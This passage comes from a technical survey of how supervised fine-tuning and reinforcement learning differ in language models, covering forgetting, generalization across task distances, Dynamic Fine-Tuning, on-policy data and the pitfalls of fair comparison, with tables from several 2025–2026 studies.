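The theorem allows for incomplete fitting if the errors add up to a finite total. In the example the total is infinite, because the error at each step is roughly the remaining probability of A. After $t$ small steps, that probability eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ grows without bound.

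A finite total error would not be enough either, contrary to the theorem. If the first update jumps to 90% B and 10% C, its error is only 0.09. Even if every later fit is exact, the policy then stays at 90 to 10 instead of returning to 75 to 25.

The proof also assumes that the available policies form an exponential family, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not. These objections don't rule out the weaker claim that RL tends to strengthen correct answers that are already likely, while SFT strengthens whatever the dataset contains. The experiments support RL's Razor better than the theorem does.

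### Which part of RL reduces forgetting

Unlike SFT, GRPO uses on-policy data, scales each update by an advantage, and usually has a KL penalty. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested these differences separately. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on following precise instructions, on general knowledge, or on an arithmetic game called Countdown. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, as well as on mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a checker had removed the incorrect ones.

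The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement. REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that does not use an advantage.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
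| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO but forgot far less than SFT, so GRPO's advantage estimate mainly helps with learning the new task. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when the Llama models trained on instructions. That leaves on-policy data as the main explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT.

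The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the SFT loss and change only the data. In one version, which Chen and colleagues call Self-SFT, the original model wrote five answers to each prompt and was then trained on the correct ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on general knowledge lost 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 11.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.5 after GRPO. This is more forgetting than RL's Razor might lead one to expect, since the correct answers are samples from the nearest correct policy.

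This is probably because five answers represent a whole distribution poorly. If only one of the five is correct, SFT trains the model to imitate only that one, and does so again in the second pass through the data. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes.

Sampling new answers at the start of each pass gave about the same accuracy as ordinary SFT or better, with little or no forgetting. The training data therefore has to come from a recent version of the model, not just any earlier one, though it doesn't have to be resampled at every step.

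*Retaining by Doing* also offers a theory. For a fixed prompt, SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy, while penalised RL minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. SFT therefore heavily penalises the model for missing any part of $\pi^*$, while RL heavily penalises it for giving answers that $\pi^*$ rarely gives. From this, one might expect SFT to preserve more of what the model could do before.

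Chen and colleagues simulated SFT and RL with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve that had to move or stretch, both methods caused heavy forgetting, though SFT caused slightly less. When the model had separate curves for the old knowledge and the new task, SFT took probability away from the old curve, while RL moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact. If the new task was far enough from the old knowledge, RL began to cause forgetting too.

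*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar two-part mixture. SFT on new data alone drives the old part's weight to zero, and mixing in old data restores that weight in proportion to the old data's share. The analysis gives RL a target that already includes the old behaviour, so the comparison with SFT is uneven. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes the general point that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as the objectives.

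### How well distance predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues also tested whether KL divergence predicted forgetting in their two smallest models. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues explained 71% with a curve. GRPO moved models furthest on the arithmetic game, where the small Llama model reached a KL divergence of 70.6 but lost nothing on other tasks. Self-SFT on general knowledge moved the small Qwen model by only 3.0, but the model lost 14.0 points.

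Part of the problem is that the KL divergence of a whole answer adds up over its tokens, so figures from different tasks are not directly comparable. The relation between KL divergence and forgetting can also fail within one task. On general knowledge, the small Llama model moved further from the original with ordinary SFT than with Self-SFT (48.4 compared with 39.3) but forgot less (28.9 points compared with 34.6). Each estimate used only 100 examples.

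Other studies also disagree on whether a model that moves further from the original forgets more. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT caused both the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting in a small mathematics model. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), however, the RL model moved further than the SFT model but kept more of its earlier ability. KL divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign, but it does not determine how much a model forgets.

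A small KL divergence is also no evidence that a new skill will carry over to other requests. The original model, with no further training, has a KL divergence of zero and forgets nothing, without having learned any new skill.

### SFT as policy gradient

Some researchers trace the difference to the SFT loss itself. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start by writing the SFT update as an average over the model's own answers:

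$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\;\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for every other answer, so only one term of the sum remains. The two probabilities in that term cancel, which makes the two sides equal. The right-hand side is a policy gradient with the unusual SFT reward described earlier, written as the product of a reward of 1 for an exact match and a weight of one over the answer's probability.

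Wu and colleagues argue that this weight makes SFT unstable and prone to overfitting, because it becomes enormous when the model finds the demonstration unlikely. To cancel it, they multiply the loss by the probability, which takes one line of code. They call the result Dynamic Fine-Tuning, and apply it to each token:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\Big[-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t\Big], \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})$$

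The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the software to treat $p_t$ as a constant when it computes the update.

The new loss, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, beat ordinary SFT on average for all five models trained on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% over five mathematics tests before this training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%. On a programming test, SFT lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 62.2% to 54.9%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 67.7%.

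The hidden reward does not explain these gains well. In the three-answer example, an RL method with this reward would get a large reward in only 10% of its samples, so its updates would be noisy. But SFT trains on C every time instead of sampling from the model, and the size of its gradient on C's logit never exceeds 1, however unlikely C is.

Removing the weight also does not turn imitation into a reward for correctness. In the example, the new loss pushes A, B and C by −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09. These pushes are a tenth the size of the SFT pushes, and they still push B down even though it is correct.

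Dynamic Fine-Tuning mainly changes how much each token counts, by multiplying the token's SFT gradient by its probability $p$. Because $p\,\nabla\log p = \nabla p$, this maximises the sum of the token probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms, as SFT does.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT push on its logit | Dynamic Fine-Tuning push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
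| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The new loss gives almost no weight to tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. That may help when those tokens are quirks of another writer's style. We can see this weighting from the loss without considering rewards.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this simpler explanation. Their derivation concerns whole answers, so it implies weighting each answer by its total probability. However, only the version that weights individual tokens worked. The model trained with whole-answer weighting scored 15.8%, slightly below the untrained model, because the probability of a whole answer is so small that the loss almost vanishes.

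Ignoring unlikely tokens should make it harder for a model to learn something new. On a test of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%.

The gains may also depend on the training setup. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, searched for the best learning rate for each method separately, because changing the weight of each token can change which rate works best. On competition mathematics, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 17.1% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 23.9% with SFT, while two models that had already had further training scored almost the same with either method. Dynamic Fine-Tuning also scored slightly lower than SFT on general reasoning in all three models, so it did not reduce forgetting. The training data, answers from DeepSeek R1, also differed from the original study's, so the learning rates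 may not fully explain the different results.

### Changes inside the network

If RL keeps a model's answers closer to the original model's, it may also change the network's internal activity less. Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to an RL model and an SFT model that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. On a measure where 1 means the internal activity has the same structure as the original model's, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

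Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, tried to identify what had changed. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on about 47,000 mathematics problems, by SFT on a larger model's reasoning or by GRPO. They then used a crosscoder, a separate network that learns a shared list of features (recurring patterns of activity) from which it can rebuild the activity of several models. Each feature has a set of decoder weights for each model, and comparing their sizes gives a score for how specific the feature is to the tuned model:

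$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert W_{\text{original}}\rVert_1 + \lVert W_{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}$$

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means it is almost unique to the tuned model.

Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training, but SFT produced many more with extreme scores. The SFT model's most distinctive features also appeared early and then changed little, while the RL model's kept changing until near the end of training. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

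Shi and colleagues next looked for features that might explain why mathematics training had helped with other subjects. They took questions that the RL model answered correctly and the original model got wrong on five science, medical and common-sense tests, and kept the features that were more active in the RL model on all five. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one.

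Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Setting them to a high value in the original models led to correct answers on 12.5% to 55.6%. On two tests that were not used to choose the features, switching them off lost correct answers on 12% to 25% of the questions, and setting them high gained correct answers on 23% to 33%. Shi and colleagues conclude that a small set of general features controls how well RL generalises.

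The selection of questions makes these results look stronger than they are. The RL model had answered every question correctly and the original model had answered every one incorrectly, so interventions could only lower the first score and raise the second. One of the two extra tests has only two options per question, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features and no scores on the remaining questions, so the experiment shows that the features affect answers but not that they improve accuracy overall. They also did not check whether SFT had strengthened the same features.

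The comparison between SFT and RL is imperfect because SFT's learning rate was 50 times that of RL, which could account for some of the larger internal changes. The test scores also combine two effects, less forgetting and new gains. On a common-sense test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT, so RL's lead there comes entirely from less forgetting. Qwen3-4B rose from 20.1% to 50.5% with RL, a real gain, but guessing among five options would score 20%, so some of the rise may come from learning to handle the question format.

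### Rewriting expert answers

If the source of the data matters most, a model should forget less during SFT when the demonstrations resemble its own writing. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports indirect evidence for this. After SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, a Gemma model forgot much more broadly than a similarly sized Qwen3 model, whose own writing was presumably closer to the demonstrations. The Qwen3 model also scored higher than the RL models on a hard science test.

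Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, tested this directly by rewriting expert answers to suit the model before ordinary SFT. Their target is the original model's distribution restricted to the set $\mathcal{C}$ of answers that agree with the expert's:

$$p_{\mathcal{C}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in \mathcal{C}]$$

In the three-answer example, if $\mathcal{C}$ contains B and C, this is again the 75 to 25 split. A model that can already solve the problem could sample from this distribution by discarding its wrong answers. For harder problems, Karan and colleagues start from the expert's answer and build up a new version in blocks:

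1. The model reads the question, the expert's answer and the first part of a draft, and continues the draft in its own words.
2. The method repeatedly cuts the draft at a random point and has the model write a new continuation.
3. It compares the old and new drafts by how likely the original model would be to write them without seeing the expert's answer, and decides which to keep.

An exact version of this procedure, known as Metropolis–Hastings sampling, would never, on average, move the data further from the original model and would eventually reach $p_{\mathcal{C}}$. To save computing time, Karan and colleagues keep whichever draft is more likely. In the example, this shortcut would eventually choose B every time, much as policy gradient does. Between 94% and 96% of the rewritten answers were still correct.

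The table shows the accuracy on each new task and the average score on older abilities. The on-policy method is GRPO for mathematics and self-distillation for the other two tasks. In self-distillation, the model learns to give the answers it would give if it could see the expert's solution.

| Task and measure | Before training | SFT on expert answers | SFT on rewritten answers | On-policy method |
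|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 34.3% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Older abilities | 59.7% | 52.0% | 58.6% | 56.8% |
| Mathematics (Qwen2.5-3B) | 31.5% | 24.3% | 49.5% | 45.7% |
| Older abilities | 42.2% | 38.9% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Medicine (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 35.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Older abilities | 59.7% | 35.3% | 51.6% | 50.1% |

In mathematics, changing only the demonstrations turned a 7-point loss into an 18-point gain. In chemistry, the lead over ordinary SFT is about 25 of 600 questions, which could be chance, but the improvement in older abilities is larger. In medicine, rewriting did not prevent forgetting. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.7% to 52.3%, below the 61.4% after ordinary SFT, although the model kept much more of its mathematical ability.

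A further experiment suggests that the answers have to suit the model being trained. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on chemistry answers rewritten for OLMo, another model of the same size, it reached 57.3%, nearly 9 points lower than with answers rewritten for Qwen. Mistakes in the final answers are unlikely to explain the gap, because about 94% were correct in both datasets.

Zhang and colleagues rewrote answers differently. At each token, they combined the probabilities from a copy of the model that is given the solution with those from a copy that is not, relying more on the first copy where it is confident. They did this only for problems the model had failed on its first attempt. SFT on DeepSeek R1's answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's competition mathematics score from 33.5% to 30.1%, while SFT on the new dataset raised it to 36.6%. But the general reasoning score fell in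 both cases, from 61.8% to 59.9% with R1's answers and to 60.3% with the new dataset. Data closer to the model's own writing can therefore help it learn a task without much reducing what it forgets elsewhere.

These results suggest that much of RL's advantage over SFT in such comparisons comes from its data rather than from the reward. The mathematics scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, though, because Karan and colleagues tuned the settings for SFT but used default settings for GRPO. Their method also needs an expert's solution to indicate which answers are acceptable, as the reward does in RL.

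When every rollout on a problem fails, the model learns nothing from it under GRPO, but rewriting an expert's solution still produces an answer to learn from. After SFT on rewritten chemistry answers, OLMo solved one test question that it had never solved before, despite repeated attempts, 67% of the time. RL can then improve the model further. GRPO raised the score of the mathematics model trained on rewritten answers from 49.5% to 54.5%, and its average score on older abilities from 42.0% to 43.0%.

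## Measuring how far a lesson carries

Many comparisons of SFT and RL use one set of familiar test questions and one set of unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar set may mix questions that differ slightly from the training data, such as in their wording, with questions that have little to do with it. A gain on one kind can then hide a loss on the other, and which method looks better may depend on which questions the researchers included.

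The June 2026 study *The Generalization Spectrum* replaces these two groups with five distances from the same training problems.

### Five distances from a training problem

The training set contains 64 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. Each asks for a program that reads some input and prints the right output, so the researchers could check an answer by running it on test cases. They chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, found difficult but could solve at least once in eight attempts. After training, they tested the model on:

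1. The same problem, with a solution in Python, as in training.
2. The same problem, with a solution in C++.
3. The same problem with a new story. For example, a maze whose squares turn to lava and back becomes a railway whose segments close for maintenance. The input, output and correct method stay the same.
4. A different problem from the same broad family, such as problems about graphs.
5. An unrelated problem from the same source.

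GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories. To check them, Gemini 3 Pro solved each retold problem without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original's tests. At each distance, the trained model made eight attempts at each of 64 problems, and its score is the share of attempts that passed all the tests.

SFT used a reference solution for each problem, with step-by-step reasoning followed by Python code. RL used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The methods learned the training problems at different speeds, so comparing the final models would confuse how much each had learned with how well it generalised. The researchers therefore saved checkpoints during training and compared SFT and RL checkpoints with the same recall, meaning the same score on the training problems.

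### Equal recall, different reach

The table shows the results at about 70% recall. It includes a second kind of SFT, in which the original model wrote the solutions and the researchers kept those that passed every test.

| Test | Before training | SFT on reference solutions | SFT on own correct answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem in Python (recall) | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Same problem in C++ | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
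| Same problem, new story | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Same family | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Unrelated | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

SFT on reference solutions raised scores in C++, made no difference on retold problems and slightly lowered scores on other problems. Its average gain over the four transfer tests was 3 percentage points, but the results ranged from a 20-point gain in C++ to a 6-point loss on other problems from the same family. RL improved the score on every test.

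The retold problems were not too hard for the model. Before any training, it solved 63% of them when the prompt included the original problem and its solution. After SFT, it seems to have failed to recognise them. GPT-5.2 sorted the failed attempts by cause. On the original problems, the number of attempts with the wrong kind of algorithm fell from 116 to 62 after SFT and to 44 after RL. On the retold problems, it fell from 177 to only 172 after SFT, but to 125 after RL. SFT taught the model which algorithm to use mostly for problems in their original wording.

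SFT on the model's own correct answers did about as well as RL on same-family and unrelated problems, so the model's performance far from the training set seems to depend largely on who wrote the answers. This SFT did much worse than RL in C++ and on retold problems, so RL's advantage there needs another explanation. SFT on the reference solutions did slightly better than SFT on the model's own answers in C++, but much worse on unrelated problems.

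*The Generalization Spectrum* attributes RL's lead in C++ mainly to fewer compilation errors, but these explain little of its lead over SFT on the model's own answers. During training, 17.6% of C++ programs failed to compile with SFT on reference solutions, 6.8% with SFT on the model's own answers, and 5.5% with RL. The model trained on its own answers still solved only 40% of the problems, compared with 63% for RL.

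RL's gain on unrelated problems (12 points) was at least as large as its gain within the same family (8 points). The model seems to have become better at programming competitions in general. It probably did not achieve either gain by carrying over a specific algorithm from one training problem.

### How secure the results are

With only 64 problems at each distance, the standard error of a score near 0.3 could be as high as 6 percentage points. Both methods were tested on the same problems, which makes the differences between them somewhat more reliable, but the main tables give no error bars or repeated training runs. Caution is also needed because SFT scored 0.32 on retold problems in the main results but 0.14 in a separate comparison of SFT settings, with the same learning rate and 500 training steps in both.

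The researchers repeated the experiment with 256 training problems. RL kept its lead in C++ and a smaller one on retold problems, but all the methods scored similarly on same-family and unrelated problems, the two types farthest from the training problems. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 50% recall, RL led SFT by 13% to 6% in C++ and by 25% to 20% on retold problems. The researchers describe the methods as converging on the two farthest types in this model too, though RL still led by 18% to 11% on same-family problems and by 9% to 7% on unrelated ones. The evidence is therefore stronger for RL's advantage close to the training problems.

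These results all come from programming competitions and fairly small models, and what holds for a 4-billion-parameter coding model may not hold for a large general assistant. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that RL's advantage over SFT in mathematical reasoning narrowed substantially in a 32-billion-parameter model, and that RL's gains were smaller in code generation.

The choice of training solutions also affects how well SFT generalises. Perplexity is one measure of how unfamiliar a solution is to the model. It is 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty and rises as the model gives the tokens lower probability. Perplexity was 1.30 for the model's own answers, 2.51 for the reference solutions and 4.29 for solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. At 60% recall, SFT on the GPT-OSS solutions scored 0.28 in C++ and 0.14 on unrelated problems, compared with 0.41 and 0.22 for SFT on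 the reference solutions.

Overtraining is a less likely reason for SFT's poor results far from the training set. SFT took 1,900 steps to reach 70% recall, which at a batch size of 64 could mean 1,900 passes over the same solutions. But its score on same-family problems had already fallen to 0.19 after 100 steps and barely changed after that.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair comparison of SFT and RL requires more than equal recall. The two methods use different kinds of data and different amounts of computation per step, so matching them on one quantity usually makes them differ on another.

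Even when SFT and GRPO are given the same prompts, they may not learn from the same ones. GRPO needs rollouts with different rewards, so it learns mostly from prompts of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on every demonstration. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that removing hard examples helps SFT in models that handle images and text. The choice of prompts can also favour RL. In the main programming experiment, each training problem was one the model could sometimes solve, so RL had successes to learn from. RL learned slowly at first on problems the model had failed in all 32 attempts, and a comparison at equal recall leaves out that delay.

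Identical prompts can still leave RL with more answers to learn from. Hou and colleagues tried four ways of matching the data, using about 14,000 to 16,000 mathematics prompts:

- One correct answer for every prompt that had one, or about 15,000 answers.
- One for every prompt that RL solved at least once, or about 10,000.
- As many correct answers to each prompt as RL produced, or about 39,000.
- As many answers as RL produced in total, including wrong ones, or about 138,000.

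Matching only the prompts favours RL, and matching the total number of rollouts removed its lead in other subjects.

Equal compute is harder to define, because methods given the same number of rollouts can differ in how many tokens they train on and how many updates they make. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to follow short chains of operations on ranges of whole numbers, such as filtering a range and adding up what is left. Chaudhry compared GRPO with SFT on the model's own correct answers, giving each method 19,200 rollouts from the same 100 prompts. On easy prompts, SFT trained on 47.2 million tokens in 6,920 updates, while GRPO trained on 12.4 million in 300 updates. On prompts of mixed difficulty, GRPO trained on more tokens than SFT (23.0 million compared with 15.9 million) but still made far fewer updates.

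*Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) shows that the choice of measure can change which method looks better. It studies language models that refine a whole answer over several passes, and compares SFT on a stronger model's answers with an RL method that combines such answers with the model's own. With the same number of answers from the stronger model, RL reached a peak accuracy of 89.5% and SFT reached 83.2%. With the same number of training steps, SFT was ahead early on and RL overtook it later. SFT also looks better if only training costs are counted and someone else has already paid for the demonstrations.

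Which method does better can also depend on the level of recall. At about 40% recall, SFT on reference solutions scored 0.41 in C++, compared with 0.34 for RL. At 70% recall, SFT scored 0.44 and RL scored 0.63. A comparison should therefore report results at several levels of recall, along with the resources used to reach them.

Comparing methods at a fixed stopping point can put SFT at a disadvantage. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that SFT models peaked on unfamiliar questions at an early checkpoint, then got worse. Adding RL later restored much of the lost ability but generally did not take the model beyond that earlier peak. An experimenter who tested only the final SFT checkpoint would mistake this recovery for a new ability. Each method's best checkpoint needs to be chosen on a separate set of questions, because choosing it on the final test questions would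 favour checkpoints that scored well by chance.

The source of the SFT answers can make either SFT or RL look better in a comparison. Hou and colleagues got better generalisation from SFT when an RL-trained version of the same model wrote the answers than when the stronger Qwen3-14B did. With one answer per prompt, a mixture of 70% from the RL-trained version and 30% from Qwen3-14B did best. SFT on an RL-trained model's answers can show what imitation can learn, but it requires running RL first.

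Finally, a fair comparison requires both methods to work properly. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software. The more serious one discarded most of the data in each update when developers used a memory-saving option. Fixing both raised an SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. Several published methods that blend SFT and RL had looked better than standard training partly because they were compared with baselines affected by these bugs. To guard against a weak SFT baseline, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for SFT on each set of prompts, but tried only one recipe for GRPO.

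### Results that would separate the explanations

The experiments so far suggest four explanations for why training carries over to new requests. They can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples select an existing ability | Training raises success on a single attempt but hardly changes success within many attempts | The model learns to solve problems it could not solve before, even in a very large number of attempts |
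| Instruction variety is decisive | SFT with varied instructions matches RL on kinds of change that neither has practised | RL still does better when both methods use the same varied instructions |
| On-policy data is decisive | SFT on fresh correct answers from the current model matches RL | RL still does better when both methods learn from equally fresh answers |
| Reward itself is decisive | Changing only the scores of the same rollouts removes the gain | Random scores work as well as accurate ones |

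*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes the test based on many attempts. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO raised the average success rate of a single sampled attempt from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. But within 64 attempts, the base model solved 98.0% of a set of 100 problems, slightly more than the GRPO models did. The selection account predicts this result, though each answer is a single whole number, so some of the base model's successes may have been lucky guesses.

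Selection does not explain every result. Qu describes earlier experiments in which models learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately and then learned through RL to calculate $f(g(x))$, which their earlier training had left out. But in Qu's own experiments with three small models, some could carry out each step reliably yet did not improve with RL because their rollouts never contained a complete solution. RL began to work after a modest amount of supervised training on combined problems.

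Random rewards also test selection, because they contain no information about which answers are right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The difference must come from the models, since the training data and rewards were identical.

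When the earlier version had written the answers, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. But one of the later version's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points. Random rewards can occasionally, but not reliably, bring out an ability the model already has.

The best evidence that instruction variety helps is still the Sokoban result, where SFT learned to use new action names once the names varied in training. The C++ results suggest that variety is not the whole explanation. Every training prompt asked for Python, yet few of the model's C++ programs failed to compile after either RL or SFT on the model's own answers. The fixed instruction seems to have done more harm when the model was also learning to imitate another writer. Training on solutions in several languages would test this, and scoring answers by the old instruction, as Lin and colleagues did,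 could show whether the failed programs were still in Python.

There is stronger evidence that on-policy data is decisive for forgetting, as in the chemistry experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, than for learning a new task. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also reports a benefit when training models to reason more briefly. Continually sampling new answers shortened the reasoning without reducing accuracy, while training on fixed batches shortened it less and made the model considerably less accurate.

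Chaudhry found that training on fresh answers explained only part of RL's lead on the number problems. Chaudhry had chosen the main comparisons and the criteria for success before training began. Using the 73 prompts that the base model sometimes solved, SFT on the model's own correct answers scored 66.9% on new problems, compared with 77.8% for GRPO. Sampling answers in three rounds, each from the latest model, raised the SFT score to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. But GRPO sampled new answers 300 times, so more frequent sampling might have closed more of the gap. On problems with larger ranges and more steps, too many of the RL models' answers hit the length limit to show how far RL's advantage carried.

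Frequent sampling may not always be necessary. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang and Chen, 2026) gives a theory of how training can work when the model's answers are refreshed only occasionally. Learning from the model's own text also does not guarantee wide generalisation. In the programming experiment, self-distillation on the model's own rollouts produced a model that, at 60% recall, scored 0.51 in C++ but only 0.13 on same-family problems and 0.16 on unrelated ones, well below the original model.

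SFT on correct answers already selects its data by checking correctness, but RL also uses the scores to make wrong answers less likely and to give more weight to rare successes. To test whether correctness matters, Chaudhry ran GRPO with other rewards on the prompts of mixed difficulty. The base model scored 67.3% on new problems. Rewarding correct answers raised this to 78.7%, while rewarding any answer in the right format lowered it to 63.7% and random rewards lowered it to 47.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

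Scores on popular benchmarks can be harder to interpret. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a well-known mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining data included the test. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated arithmetic problems, the Qwen model improved steadily only with accurate rewards. However, Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, so prior exposure to a test cannot explain every such gain. A higher score after RL is therefore weak evidence that the reward was responsible, unless the same model fails to improve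 with random rewards.

Wrong answers may also be useful for more than showing the model what to avoid. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that penalising them helped RL models keep generalising, and that RL worked best when models learned from both right and wrong answers. But *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that SFT generalises better to other subjects when its demonstrations include reasoning that led to wrong answers. SFT makes such reasoning more likely, so the benefit cannot come from penalising it.

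## Training on one subject and testing on others

Developers often use mathematics to train reasoning because a program can check the answers, but most users ask about other things. In the experiments below, nearly all the training prompts are mathematics problems, while the tests cover science, programming, medicine and everyday requests. In early experiments, RL generalised far better than SFT. Longer SFT runs, and SFT runs with more answers per problem, have since closed much of the gap, although the best of these SFT models were trained on text written by RL-trained models.

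### How far mathematics training carries

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. They measured transfer by comparing each model's relative gain on a group of tests $g$ with its relative gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}},\qquad G_g=\mathrm{mean}_{b\in g}\Big(\frac{s'_b}{s_b}-1\Big)$$

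Here $s_b$ is the base model's score on test $b$, $s'_b$ is the trained model's score, and $G_g$ is the average relative gain over the tests in the group. RL models had consistently higher values than SFT models. On tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation, the SFT models' values were often negative. However, the models also differed in developer, size and training data.

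Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B and kept only those with the right final answer. One SFT dataset had long chains of thought, and the other had the shorter solutions that Qwen3-32B generates with its "thinking" mode switched off. They trained the RL copy using GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

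| Test (score in %) | Base model | SFT, long chains of thought | SFT, shorter solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
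| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| Common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

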